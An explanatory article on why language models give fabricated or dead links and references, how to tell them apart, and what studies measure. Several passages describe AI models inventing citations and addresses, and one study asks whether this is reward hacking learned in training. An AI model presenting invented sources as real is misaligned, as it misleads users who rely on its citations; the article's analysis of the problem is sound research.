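# Fabricated and dead links in language model answers and how to verify them

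## What is the difference between a fabricated link and a dead one?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often back up their answers with web addresses. Some of these addresses don't open, and others lead to a page about something else. A *fabricated link* is an address that a model made up, for a page that did not exist when the model wrote it (many papers call this a "hallucinated URL"). A *dead link* is an address that does not open now, whatever the reason. If its page once existed, the link is *stale*. Models also produce *fabricated references*, which are citations of papers, court cases or reports that do not exist, and names of software packages that nobody has published.

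Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether street trees make a city cooler and gets the answer below. The answer is an illustration, and its addresses end in `.example` instead of `.com` or `.org`.

> Yes. The city's shade map shows tree cover street by street (`maps.citycouncil.example/trees/shade`). A 2014 survey found that shaded pavements were several degrees cooler at midday (`heatlab.example/2014/pavement-survey`). The health ministry recommends planting around schools (`healthministry.example/guidance/school-shade-2023`). Trees also cut household cooling bills by a fifth (`energyagency.example/cooling-bills`).

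The shade map link is sound because it opens and shows what the answer says. The pavement survey link is stale because the laboratory dropped the page when it rebuilt its website. The link to the ministry's guidance on school shade is fabricated. The ministry never published any such guidance, and the model put the address together from parts that look right for a ministry. The energy agency's page opens, but it is about insulation and doesn't mention trees.

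Someone who clicks all four links will see two pages and two error messages. The error messages may well be identical, even though the pavement survey had a real source and the ministry guidance was made up.

### What happens on a click

MDN's *What is a URL?*, a page from Mozilla's reference site for web developers, compares a web address to a postal one, with the domain name as the town and the path as the building. In `maps.citycouncil.example/trees/shade`, the domain name is everything before the first slash and the path is `/trees/shade`. The parts of a domain name are read from right to left. web.dev, another guide for developers, calls `citycouncil.example` the registrable domain, the part the council had to register. Adding `maps` in front makes a subdomain. The council can create as many subdomains as it likes, and it controls the paths too. web.dev warns that a path often doesn't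 correspond to a folder on a disk, even though it looks like one. The site's software determines what to send for each path, including paths that match nothing.

When someone clicks a link, the browser first looks up the domain name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, to find the server. If the name isn't there, the lookup returns the code NXDOMAIN and the attempt ends. *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024) defines this code as meaning that the domain name does not exist. If the lookup succeeds, the browser requests the path, and the server replies with a three-digit status code, usually along with a page.

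| Status code | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 200 OK | The server sent a page | Whether it is the right page |
| 403 Forbidden | The server won't give the page to this visitor | Usually, whether the page exists |
| 404 Not Found | The server has no page to show at this path | Whether there ever was one |
| 429 Too Many Requests | The visitor sent too many requests in a short time | Everything about the page |

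A 404, the error code most people know, doesn't show whether a link is dead or fabricated. Under the web's protocol standard, which the IETF (the internet's main technical standards body) publishes, a 404 does not indicate whether the absence is temporary or permanent, and a server may also send one to hide a page that exists. A separate code, 410 Gone, is for pages removed for good, but site owners don't have to use it. The Queensland Government's *HTTP status references* prescribe a 404 in four situations: a page under review, a restricted page that the visitor is not supposed to know about, an address with no page, and an address where nobody is certain whether a page ever existed.

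Codes 403 and 429 often reflect a site's defences against automated visitors. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defined 429 for sites that limit how often one visitor may send requests. It also allowed an overloaded server to drop the connection instead, which can make a live page look as if its server is missing. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used an automated browser to reopen 600 addresses that three models had cited and that had given an automatic checker an unclear result. Of the 383 that had returned a 403, 99.7% were not dead, and of the 110 that had returned a 429, 99.1% were not.

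"Not dead" is a fairly weak verdict for the links that returned 403 errors, though. Most of them (83.8%) still showed a paywall or some other block, which proves that the publisher's site is running but not that the article exists. A fabricated path on the same site might well be blocked in the same way.

Conversely, a link can return a 200 code even though the cited page is gone. Some sites respond to a request for a missing page with an apology and a 200 code (a "soft 404"), or redirect the visitor to their home page. *MegaWika 2* (2025), a collection of Wikipedia articles and the pages they cite, lists such disguised error pages among the junk that a more permissive collection method would have let in. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig (2014), in *Perma*, measured how often this happens in US Supreme Court opinions, where the footnotes make clear what each link was for. Research assistants checked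 the 353 links that returned a 200 against what the opinions had cited. Only 277 still led to the cited material. Of the other 76, 32 redirected elsewhere and 29 were disguised error pages.

### Invented paths and invented domains

The ministry link in the example has a real domain and an invented path, so the name lookup succeeds and the ministry's server replies, normally with a 404. Only the ministry can put a page at that address.

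Now suppose the model had written `schoolshade.example/guidance` instead, with a domain that nobody owns. The lookup fails, so no server receives the request, no status code comes back, and the reader sees just another broken link. A stranger can register the invented domain, usually for a few dollars, and then control what everyone who follows the link sees. A *phantom domain* is a domain that models invent and that someone else could register or has registered.

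An invented subdomain such as `guidance.healthministry.example` would usually fail at the lookup, as an invented domain does, but only the ministry can create it. On shared hosting, however, a stranger may be able to register the invented name, as with an invented `.com`. For example, web.dev lists `github.io` as a public suffix, meaning a name under which other people can register their own.

Someone else can also take over a real domain when its owner stops paying for it. Justice Samuel Alito cited a web page in a 2011 Supreme Court opinion on violent video games, and somebody later took over the address to joke about the citation. ABA Journal's *Link rot in SCOTUS decisions documented* quotes the new message: "Aren't you glad you didn't cite to this Web page?" The link still opened, so it would have passed a check that only tested whether links open.

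Language models can also invent the names of software packages. Programmers install shared software by name from a *package registry*, a public catalogue such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, which delivers whatever files are published under that name. On both registries, anyone with a free account can generally publish under a name that nobody has taken. An invented package name therefore behaves much like an invented domain. The installation fails until a stranger registers the name, and then it succeeds and puts the stranger's code on the programmer's machine. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

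### Four questions to ask of a link

"Fabricated" describes how a link came about, and that never changes afterwards. "Dead" describes whether it opens, which can change from one day to the next. (During the US government shutdown of late 2013, as Zittrain and colleagues note, thousands of normally stable federal pages went offline for a while.) All four combinations occur:

| | Opens now | Does not open now |
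|---|---|---|
| **A page once existed at the address** | Sound link, or a page that doesn't say what the answer claims | Stale link: dead but never fabricated |
| **The model made the address up** | Fabricated link that opens, for instance because a stranger registered the domain | Fabricated link that is also dead |

Anyone checking a link therefore has several things to find out, and an answer to one of them doesn't carry over to the others:

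- Does the address open?
- Is it the page, and the publisher, that the answer claims?
- Does the page *support* the claim, in the sense that it says what the answer says?
- Is it safe to act on, for example by entering a password or installing the code?

The energy agency's page opens and comes from the right publisher, but it doesn't support the claim. A stranger who owns an invented domain could publish a page there that repeats the model's claim word for word, but that page wouldn't come from the claimed publisher and might not be safe. The pavement survey doesn't open, but it may have supported the claim, and a saved copy could still show that it did.

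A *reachability check*, the simplest automatic test, tests only whether the address opens. An *existence check* looks up a name or reference in a registry or database. Neither check tests whether the source supports the claim or whether the link is safe.

### Memory and retrieval

*Parametric memory* is what a model can produce from its trained weights alone. The weights encode patterns from the training text rather than a list of addresses, so the model writes an address the way it writes a sentence, one likely fragment after another. This can reproduce the exact address of a well-known page, but for an obscure page it can produce the right domain with a plausible path that does not lead to a page. Even a correctly reproduced address may be dead, because the page may have disappeared since the training data was collected.

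With *retrieval grounding*, software fetches pages for the question and adds their text to the model's input, and the model answers from those pages and cites them. A *deep research agent* searches and reads in many steps before it writes a long report. Rao and colleagues point out that a system that retrieves from a known collection cannot, by construction, fabricate addresses. Commercial products that search the open web may lack that guarantee, because the model can still write an address from parametric memory in an answer otherwise based on fetched pages. Retrieval can also produce stale links, since a search index can list pages that are no longer available.

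### How fast ordinary pages disappear

Some dead links in AI answers point to real pages that have since disappeared, so any failure rate should be compared with the rate at which web pages disappear anyway. In the best-known study of that rate, *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) at the Pew Research Center took about a million pages from a web archive, roughly 91,000 for each year from 2013 to 2023, and tried to open them in October 2023. A quarter were gone, 16% from sites that still worked and 9% because the whole domain had stopped working. Older pages were more likely to be gone, with losses of 38% for pages from 2013, about one in five for those from 2021, and 8% for those from 2023.

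These numbers are conservative because Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as lost only if its domain was missing from the DNS or its server returned one of nine error codes. They counted soft 404s as accessible and did not check whether a page's content had changed.

A random page is also not quite the right comparison for a citation, which somebody chose to include. In the same study, 5% of outside links on news pages were dead, as were 6% of links on government pages and 11% of the reference links on English Wikipedia. So an AI answer in which a few percent of the links are dead is no worse than what people publish, and that rate alone is no evidence of fabrication. (A system that had just fetched its pages ought to do better than this, since its links have had no time to age.)

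Links in legal citations fail much more often, partly because Zittrain and colleagues counted a link as failed if the cited material was gone, even if the link still opened. By June 2013, half of the 555 links in Supreme Court opinions since 1996 no longer led to the cited material. Their more famous figure of over 70% for three Harvard law journals looks too high. They drew the hand-checked sample separately for each status code, so error responses made up more than half of it, even though 60–67% of all the journals' links had returned a 200 (success) code. Of the 200s they checked, 64–68% still held the cited material. Multiplying these percentages gives roughly 38–46% of all links still good, which puts the loss nearer 54–62%, still a majority.

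Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that 40% of about 88,000 external links on *New York Times* pages from 2013 are dead. It also cites an Old Dominion University study that found 65% of 27.3 million addresses from 1996 to 2021 were dead in 2023.

Researchers use the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages, to tell stale links from fabricated ones. Rao and colleagues classify a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine has ever saved a copy of the page and as fabricated if it has not. The rule is practical, but it misses fabricated links that open, because it applies only to dead ones. It also mislabels a link to a real page as fabricated if nobody saved a copy before the page vanished.

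The second error could be large. When the Internet Archive looked up 5.4 million addresses from Pew's data, 26% were dead, including 16% that had a saved copy. The other 10%, nearly four in ten of the dead pages, had also been real, but the rule would call them all fabricated. Rao and colleagues describe their fabrication rates as lower bounds, but acknowledge in the same footnote that missing copies push the rates up.

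The error is probably smaller for the pages that models cite, since pages that people link to tend to get saved. *MegaWika 2* notes that Wikipedia has used bots to archive its sources since 2015. The Wayback Machine held copies of 96% of the dead *New York Times* links, although the Internet Archive built that sample from its own holdings, which favoured archived pages. A saved copy is strong evidence that a page was real, while the lack of one is weaker evidence that it wasn't, especially if few people ever linked to the page.

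## Why do language models invent addresses and references?

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. The software adds one of the more likely tokens to the text, then the process repeats. The model writes web addresses the same way, and nothing checks whether the page exists unless other software is set up to do so.

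### An address, piece by piece

The street-tree answer contains the fabricated link `healthministry.example/guidance/school-shade-2023`. Just before the link, the model had written that the health ministry recommends planting around schools. The probabilities below are made up, and real tokens are often shorter than these pieces.

| Next piece | Probability | Why it is likely |
|---|---|---|
| `healthministry.example` | 97% | The sentence names the ministry, and many pages link to its site |
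| `/guidance/` | 80% | Most of the ministry's advice has addresses that start this way |
| `school-` | 70% | The sentence is about schools |
| `shade-` | 60% | The question is about trees and heat |
| `2023` | 40% | Other guidance pages end in a recent year |

These numbers measure only how well each piece fits the text before it, not the probability that the page exists. If the ministry had published a popular page at `/guidance/school-trees-2021`, the training text would have contained that address many times, and `trees` would have become the most likely piece after `school-`. Without such a page, the model still has to assign probability to possible next pieces, and it gives more to words that suit the topic.

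Multiplying the five numbers gives about 13%, the chance of getting exactly this address. A second attempt would therefore probably produce a slightly different fake address. When Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, tested ChatGPT in June 2024, repeating a question sometimes produced small variations on the same fake address.

One of its tests shows how closely an invented address can resemble a real one. When asked who first exposed the use of copyrighted novels in Books3, a dataset for training AI, ChatGPT correctly named *The Atlantic* and the writer Alex Reisner. It then gave a link with the first path below. The second is the real path of one of Reisner's articles.

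- `technology/archive/2023/09/books3-dataset-ai-copyright-infringement/675324`
- `technology/archive/2023/09/books3-database-generative-ai-training-copyright-infringement/675363`

The section, year and month are right, and an editor could have chosen the keywords. The number is only 39 off, presumably because the magazine numbers its articles roughly in order. But the link works only with the exact number, and a model can't infer the last digits from a pattern.

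The invented link redirected to a different technology story from the same month. Another invented *Atlantic* link, supposedly to an investigation of the film director Bryan Singer, redirected to a story about Boko Haram. Neither led to an error page, so a reachability check would have passed both.

Fabricated references also mix real parts. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) describes a marketing paper that GPT-4.1 invented by combining a real journal, real researchers' surnames and the opening words of a real title. The most likely parts are often the same across models, so several models may invent the same name, which makes some invented names worth registering.

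### Why obscure sources fare worse

If exact recall depends on repetition, models should invent more references on topics that people write about less. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues tested this within a single field in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025). In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write two short literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, then searched for all 176 works it cited. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder (4 of 68), 28% on binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48). Major depressive disorder has been studied heavily and has a much larger literature than the other two.

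Narrowing the question had a less consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o fabricated 46% of references in a review of digital treatments and 17% in a general overview. For body dysmorphic disorder, the overview was worse, with 32% fabricated against 24% in the review. The study covers only six answers, one per prompt, and references within one answer are hardly independent. The gap between depression and the other two disorders is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages could easily change on a second run.

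In a much larger experiment, the real papers that GPT-4o recalled were mostly highly cited ones. For *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the details of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references for each without using search. About 43% of the roughly 275,000 suggestions matched a real publication, though the strict matching probably missed some. Around 90% of the real ones were among the most cited 10% of papers for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share in the papers' actual reference lists.

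Newer models also favor highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compares ten models. The median citation count of their confirmed references ranged from 359 to 1,132, in fields where the median paper has 50 to 100 citations. The two models that fabricated most, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, also showed the weakest preference for famous papers. This would be consistent with models fabricating more when they try to cite obscure papers, though two models are weak evidence.

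These comparisons can't directly show how the rate of invention varies with a paper's fame, because an invented paper has no citation count. Niimi partly avoided this problem by examining references that were partly right. Of 100 computer science references from GPT-4.1, 15 were entirely correct, 17 were invented, and 68 pointed to a real paper but got some details wrong. Among the real papers, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the citation count. The model began to shift from piecing references together to reciting them at around 90 citations, and its recall was nearly word for word above about 1,250. Those thresholds come from one small sample and shouldn't be applied to other models or fields.

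GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than other details. It almost never got journals and co-authors right for less-cited papers, and improved only from around 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers were erratic even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and lead authors in all sorts of writing but give page numbers only in reference lists. A web address is more like a page number than a title, since writers often put it behind linked text and rarely repeat it elsewhere.

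Linardon and colleagues found the same weakness in DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles and that also work as links. When GPT-4o cited real works, it got the DOI wrong in over a third of cases, more often than any other detail. It got the author list wrong in 15%. So a model can identify a real source correctly and still give a bad link to it. The fabricated references often came with DOIs too, and 21 of those 33 DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles.

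### Does the model "know" that a reference is invented?

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues had each of several models produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics and used exact-match web searches to sort the real from the invented. Then, borrowing a technique from police interviews, they asked the same model three times, in separate sessions, who wrote each work, and measured how well the answers agreed. The models tended to name the same authors each time for real works but different authors for invented ones.

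With GPT-4, this agreement score ranked a real title above an invented one about 88% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Asking GPT-4 ten times whether the title existed worked about as well. Neither method was effective with the smaller Llama 2 models.

GPT-4's weights therefore held information that could often distinguish real titles from invented ones, even though 47% of the titles it wrote were invented. This is knowledge only in a fairly thin sense, because the information came out only under repeated questioning and the model didn't use it when writing a list of titles in the ordinary way. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that better ways of generating text could reduce the problem, and that it was less clear whether the training had to change.

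The test can also fail when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and then named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*, and the two titles were so close that they were the most likely answer every time. Consistent answers can come from a strong pattern as well as from memory, and an invented web address that follows a site's usual format also reflects a strong pattern.

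### The argument that training rewards guessing

If a model's weights can often flag a doubtful reference, why doesn't the model leave it out? *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, gives a two-part answer.

The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let anyone work them out. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors:

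> error rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their number is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. Pretraining pushes miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, towards zero. The last digits of an *Atlantic* address are much like a birthday, but the rest of the address follows patterns, so the theorem gives no error rate for whole links.

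A finished product can avoid this limit by answering "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, though it would then no longer imitate its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers don't end up with such a model because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure would average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The researchers propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only above 90% confidence.

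*Incentives or Ontology?*, a 2025 paper, rejects this whole explanation. It argues that a language model can only guess, so incentives can change the style of its output but can't stop it from inventing. A model does lack a separate mode for looking facts up, but "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training or instructions can make it more likely.

An experiment on open models supports that objection and tests the incentive argument. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared three pretrained models with nine versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions and give preferred answers. All twelve answered 900 questions under four prompts. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, 32% of answers contained a citation, compared with 68% without that instruction.

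When the prompt instead asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misattributed citation rose from 34% to 74% in the further-trained models. It fell from 9% to 1% in the pretrained models, but they seldom cited anything, so the low rate isn't evidence of caution. Answer length doesn't explain the effect, because the rate was 28 percentage points lower when a prompt asked for similarly long answers without mentioning sources than when it asked for citations.

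This fits the idea that training teaches models to produce things that look like sources. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that further training would raise fabrication most on questions with a real but obscure source, and it didn't. Most of the rise came in the first stage of further training, when a model imitates example answers and isn't yet rewarded for good ones. The model therefore seems to be learning what a cited answer looks like more than learning to please a grader. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", since plain obedience to a request for citations could produce the same numbers. The experiment covered no closed commercial models.

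Researchers have also trained models with rewards that penalise errors and permit abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that these methods have the drawback of building in one fixed level of risk tolerance. A model trained to be cautious about medical references would be just as cautious when someone only wants ideas for further reading.

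### Why access to search does not settle it

When a model answers from fetched pages, the software can copy each address from its record of those pages, or the model can write the address token by token, as in the ministry example. A model writing the address is much more likely to get it right if the correct one is in its input, but it can still produce a variation, a blend of several addresses, or one from memory.

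Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026) describes a customer support chatbot that finds up to five relevant help articles, includes them in full in the prompt, and instructs the model to answer only from them. The articles contain many links, but the model still invented links "frequently" (the post gives no rate). Yelp solved the problem by checking, outside the model, that every link in an answer comes from one of the retrieved articles. Yelp doesn't say whether the prompt included the addresses behind the articles' links. If it included only the clickable words, the model had no addresses to copy.

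Yelp's account is first-hand because it built the system, but outsiders studying commercial chatbots have to infer the cause from the output. Nieman Lab found that ChatGPT invented links to at least ten news publishers that had licensing deals with OpenAI, including the Associated Press and the *Financial Times*. Most of the tests used GPT-4o with web browsing. OpenAI had recently introduced a browsing format that placed links in parentheses after a statement, and these links were far more accurate than those elsewhere in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT did worst when the reporter asked for a link to a story it had already identified.

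Presumably, software supplied most of the parenthesised links and the model wrote the others. OpenAI declined to explain how either kind worked, and said that the citation features it had promised publishers had not launched yet. One reporter ran these tests, and the product has changed a great deal since 2024. The tests show that browsing did not prevent invented links then, but not how common such links are now.

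Rao and colleagues provide stronger evidence from the dead links of four older OpenAI models with search, two versions each of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Their percentages imply about 110 dead links, and the Wayback Machine had no copy of any of them. When the Internet Archive checked Pew's data, about six in ten dead pages had a copy. If the 110 links had died through ordinary link rot, some would almost certainly have copies too, so most of these addresses were probably never real, even though the models could search.

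Why this happens inside any particular product is still conjecture. Kalai and colleagues expect models to keep guessing when a search finds no clear answer, because the scoring still rewards it. Rao and colleagues suggest that deep research agents may blend address patterns from the many pages they read. OpenAI's agent invented fewer links than Google's. Rao and colleagues think this may be because it was limited to addresses it had visited, but they could not inspect either product.

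## How often do links in AI answers fail to open?

In 2025, about 1–2% of the links that ChatGPT cited in everyday answers led to a 404 error. In reports by Google's deep research agent, 18.5% of the links were dead. When journalists asked the chatbot Grok 3 for the source of a news excerpt, 77% of the attempts ended at an error page. All three products could search the web. They differ in quality, but the researchers also gave them different tasks and counted failures differently.

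### Ten systems on the same research tasks

Rao and colleagues published the broadest comparison in April 2026. They used answers that other researchers had collected for DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. DRBench appeared in June 2025, so the answers come from models of about that time. Rao and colleagues extracted every web address from the text of the answers and requested each one. They counted a link as dead if the connection failed or timed out, or the server returned any error code except 403. They counted a dead link as fabricated if the Wayback Machine had no copy of the page.

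The table shows seven of the ten systems, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The last column is the fabricated rate multiplied by the average number of links per answer.

| System | Links | Dead | Fabricated | Fabricated links per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% (5.8–10.0) | 3.0% (1.7–4.4) | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% (7.1–9.7) | 3.2% (2.4–4.1) | 0.6 |
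| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% (9.1–11.0) | 3.5% (3.0–4.1) | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% (4.8–7.1) | 4.8% (3.8–5.9) | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% (3.0–7.7) | 5.4% (3.0–7.7) | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% (5.9–11.6) | 8.8% (6.2–11.6) | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% (17.8–19.2) | 13.3% (12.7–13.9) | 15 |

Across all ten systems, the fabricated rate ranged from 3.0% to 13.3% and the dead rate from 5.4% to 18.5%.

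The number of fabricated links in an answer depends on both the fabrication rate and how many links the answer contains. Google's agent averaged 113 links per report, so its 13.3% rate means about 15 fabricated links per report. OpenAI's agent averaged 41 links, of which about 1.4 were fabricated. GPT-4o with search had more than twice the rate of OpenAI's agent, but it gave only about four links per answer, so it produced roughly one fabricated link for every three answers.

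Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents fabricate links more often than ordinary chatbots with search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. This conclusion rests more on one Google product than on deep research agents in general, because the 10.7% pools two agents and Google's supplied nearly three quarters of the links. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5% of its links, which is below the chatbot average.

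The confidence intervals also look too narrow. They are about as wide as they would be if every link were independent, but the 11,309 links from Google's agent come from only 100 reports, and a report with one invented address may well contain several.

The choice of systems is another weak point. DRBench had outputs from 23 systems, but Rao and colleagues left out 13, mostly for lack of usable data. Three of the excluded systems had a fabrication rate of 100%, which Rao and colleagues treated as an anomaly. The remaining ten systems account for about 23,000 links, fewer than half of the 53,090 in the paper's abstract.

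### How much the archive rule can be trusted

The accuracy of the fabricated rates depends on the Wayback Machine's coverage. *How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues, 2012) sampled addresses from web directories, link-sharing services and search engines. Between 35% and 90% of the addresses had a copy in at least one public archive, depending on the sample. *Who and What Links to the Internet Archive* (2013) examined addresses that visitors looked up in the Wayback Machine but did not find. About a quarter of those requested by people, and a third of those requested by automated programs, still opened on the live web.

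The archive has grown a great deal since then, but it still lacked many of the addresses checked in a recent audit of AI citations. In September 2026 a firm called Haus Research audited links that Perplexity's models gave in answers about technology companies. According to The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026), the Wayback Machine had never saved 25.1% of the addresses. Some of these may have been invented, so the share of real pages without a copy could be lower.

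These figures allow a rough correction of the rates in the table. The dead links that do have a copy are only part of all the stale ones:

> stale links = dead links with a copy ÷ share of real pages that have a copy

For Google's agent, 5.2% of all links were dead but had an archived copy. If a quarter of real pages have no archived copy, as the Perplexity audit suggests, then about 6.9% of the links were stale and 11.6% were fabricated, instead of 13.3%. In the Internet Archive's check of Pew's dead pages, nearly four in ten had no copy. Using that rate lowers the fabricated share to about 10%.

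The first correction reduces the fabricated rate for OpenAI's agent from 3.5% to 1.3%, and the second reduces it to zero. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate falls from 3.2% to 1.6% with the first correction and to almost zero with the second. Google's agent therefore very probably fabricated many links, but ordinary link rot could explain most or all of the links counted as fabricated for OpenAI's agent and the Claude models.

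This fits badly with the paper's description of its rates as "conservative lower bounds". One of the reasons it gives is that incomplete archive coverage can make a fabricated link look stale, but a gap in the archive actually makes a stale link look fabricated. Another is that the researchers left out 403 responses, nearly all of which came from working sites. Leaving live links out of a count of dead ones is correct, but it doesn't make the count conservative.

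Rao and colleagues report that their main count also treated failed connections as dead links. When they later reopened 65 such links in an automated browser, about half led to a working or blocked page, so these false alarms push the rates up.

Some errors lower the rates, because the rule misses fabricated links that open or return a 403. Nobody has measured how many such links there are, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

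Other researchers have already adopted the rule. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, applies the rule only to links that return a 404 or 410. That avoids the problem with failed connections, but the study still reports the result as a lower bound.

The abstract also reports that some models "fabricate every non-resolving URL", referring to the four OpenAI models whose dead links all lacked saved copies. Each of these models had between 18 and 35 dead links. GPT-4.1 had 18, and even with no copies found, the true share with copies could still be as high as 15%. Pooling the four models gives stronger evidence, but finding no copies for all four could have a technical cause, since they come from one company. For example, a tracking tag at the end of each address might have stopped the lookup from finding the saved copy.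 Rao and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

### Do some subjects have more dead links?

Rao and colleagues also ran three newer models on ExpertQA, which has 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. The models produced 168,021 addresses, of which 8.2% were dead. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper reports no fabrication rates for ExpertQA, so its range of 3–13% for fabricated addresses comes from DRBench alone.

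The researchers took the DRBench addresses from the text of the answers, but they took the ExpertQA addresses from the records that each company's search tool returns along with an answer. Those records can include pages that the search found but the model never cited. GPT-5.1 averaged 46 addresses per question in the ExpertQA records, but it gave only 11 in a later experiment in which it could check its links before answering. The checking may have made it more selective, but the gap is large. The ExpertQA rates may therefore depend more on how up to date each search index was than on the links the models wrote.

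With that caveat, these are the dead rates for some of the fields:

| Field | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.3% | 11.7% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Classical studies | 7.1% | 13.8% | 7.6% | 11.1% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 17.4% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| Psychology | 14.7% | 8.6% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| Economics | 6.1% | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
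| Business | 5.0% | 6.6% | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Rao and colleagues suggest that links to medical pages often fail because health organisations frequently update, move or delete the pages. That can't be the whole explanation, because it should affect all three models about equally, yet Claude's failure rate for medicine was more than three times Gemini's. A difference between the search tools seems more likely. Theology's top ranking is also uncertain, because its confidence interval runs from 8.1% to 14.6%.

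Rao and colleagues couldn't test GPT-5.1's Reddit links in bulk because Reddit strictly limits automated requests. They opened some by hand, found that they worked, and counted all 15,273 as live. These links made up 18% of GPT-5.1's addresses, and excluding them would raise its dead rate from 8.5% to 10.4%, the highest of the three models.

### Links in everyday use

Ahrefs and SE Ranking, two companies that sell search marketing tools, have counted broken links in AI products on a much larger scale. Both also sell ways to monitor the problem, so they have some commercial interest in it.

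In *How Often Do AI Assistants Hallucinate Links?*, Law (2025) examined 16 million addresses for Ahrefs in two tests. The first covered links that people had clicked, using data from websites that run Ahrefs' analytics software. Law counted a page as a likely 404 if its title contained "404" or "not found". Of the 8.3 million addresses that people reached through ChatGPT, 1.01% were likely 404s, compared with 0.15% of those they reached through Google Search. The rate was 0.58% for Claude and between 0.1% and 0.35% for Copilot, Perplexity, Gemini and Mistral.

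The second test covered links that assistants had cited, whether or not anyone clicked them. Of ChatGPT's links, 2.38% returned a 404 error, compared with 0.84% of the top 20 Google results for 400,000 searches. The rates for Perplexity (0.87%) and Gemini (0.86%) were close to Google's. Law suggests that these two assistants may take their links from Google's index. If so, their answers would include dead links from that index but add few others.

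The rate for ChatGPT's cited links is about 1.5 percentage points above the baseline, and only this excess could point to fabrication. But Law could look up a status only for addresses already in Ahrefs' database of crawled pages, which included 62% of the addresses from ChatGPT. A crawler finds pages mainly by following links, so it will usually miss an address that a model has just made up.

Over three months in early 2025, ChatGPT sent visitors to about 70 nonexistent addresses on SE Ranking's website. Other sites linked to only around 20 of them. If that is typical, a crawler would never come across most fabricated links.

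Law's headline figure is that AI assistants send visitors to 404 pages 2.87 times as often as Google does. That figure gives six assistants equal weight, so Mistral's rate, based on 8 missing pages, counts as much as ChatGPT's, based on 84,465. Pooling all the addresses gives a rate of 0.88%, nearly six times Google's. But AI assistants supplied only about 0.25% of the average website's traffic, and Law concludes that the problem is minor for most site owners.

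SE Ranking avoided the database problem by requesting every address directly (Deda, 2025, *ChatGPT is twice as likely to lead users to broken links*). It gave ChatGPT 100,000 prompts and collected about 160,000 addresses. After it excluded the 9% that returned a 403, 1.22% of the rest returned a 404. The rate was 0.87% for Google's AI Mode, 0.65% for ordinary Google results and 0.56% for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its results.

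SE Ranking's more complete check found only half of Ahrefs' rate for ChatGPT, which is a bit surprising. SE Ranking published three months later, so ChatGPT may have improved. But the two companies used different prompts and neither repeated its test, so the difference is poor evidence of a trend.

Both companies' 404 counts miss links to unregistered domains, because there is no server to send a 404 and no website to record the visit.

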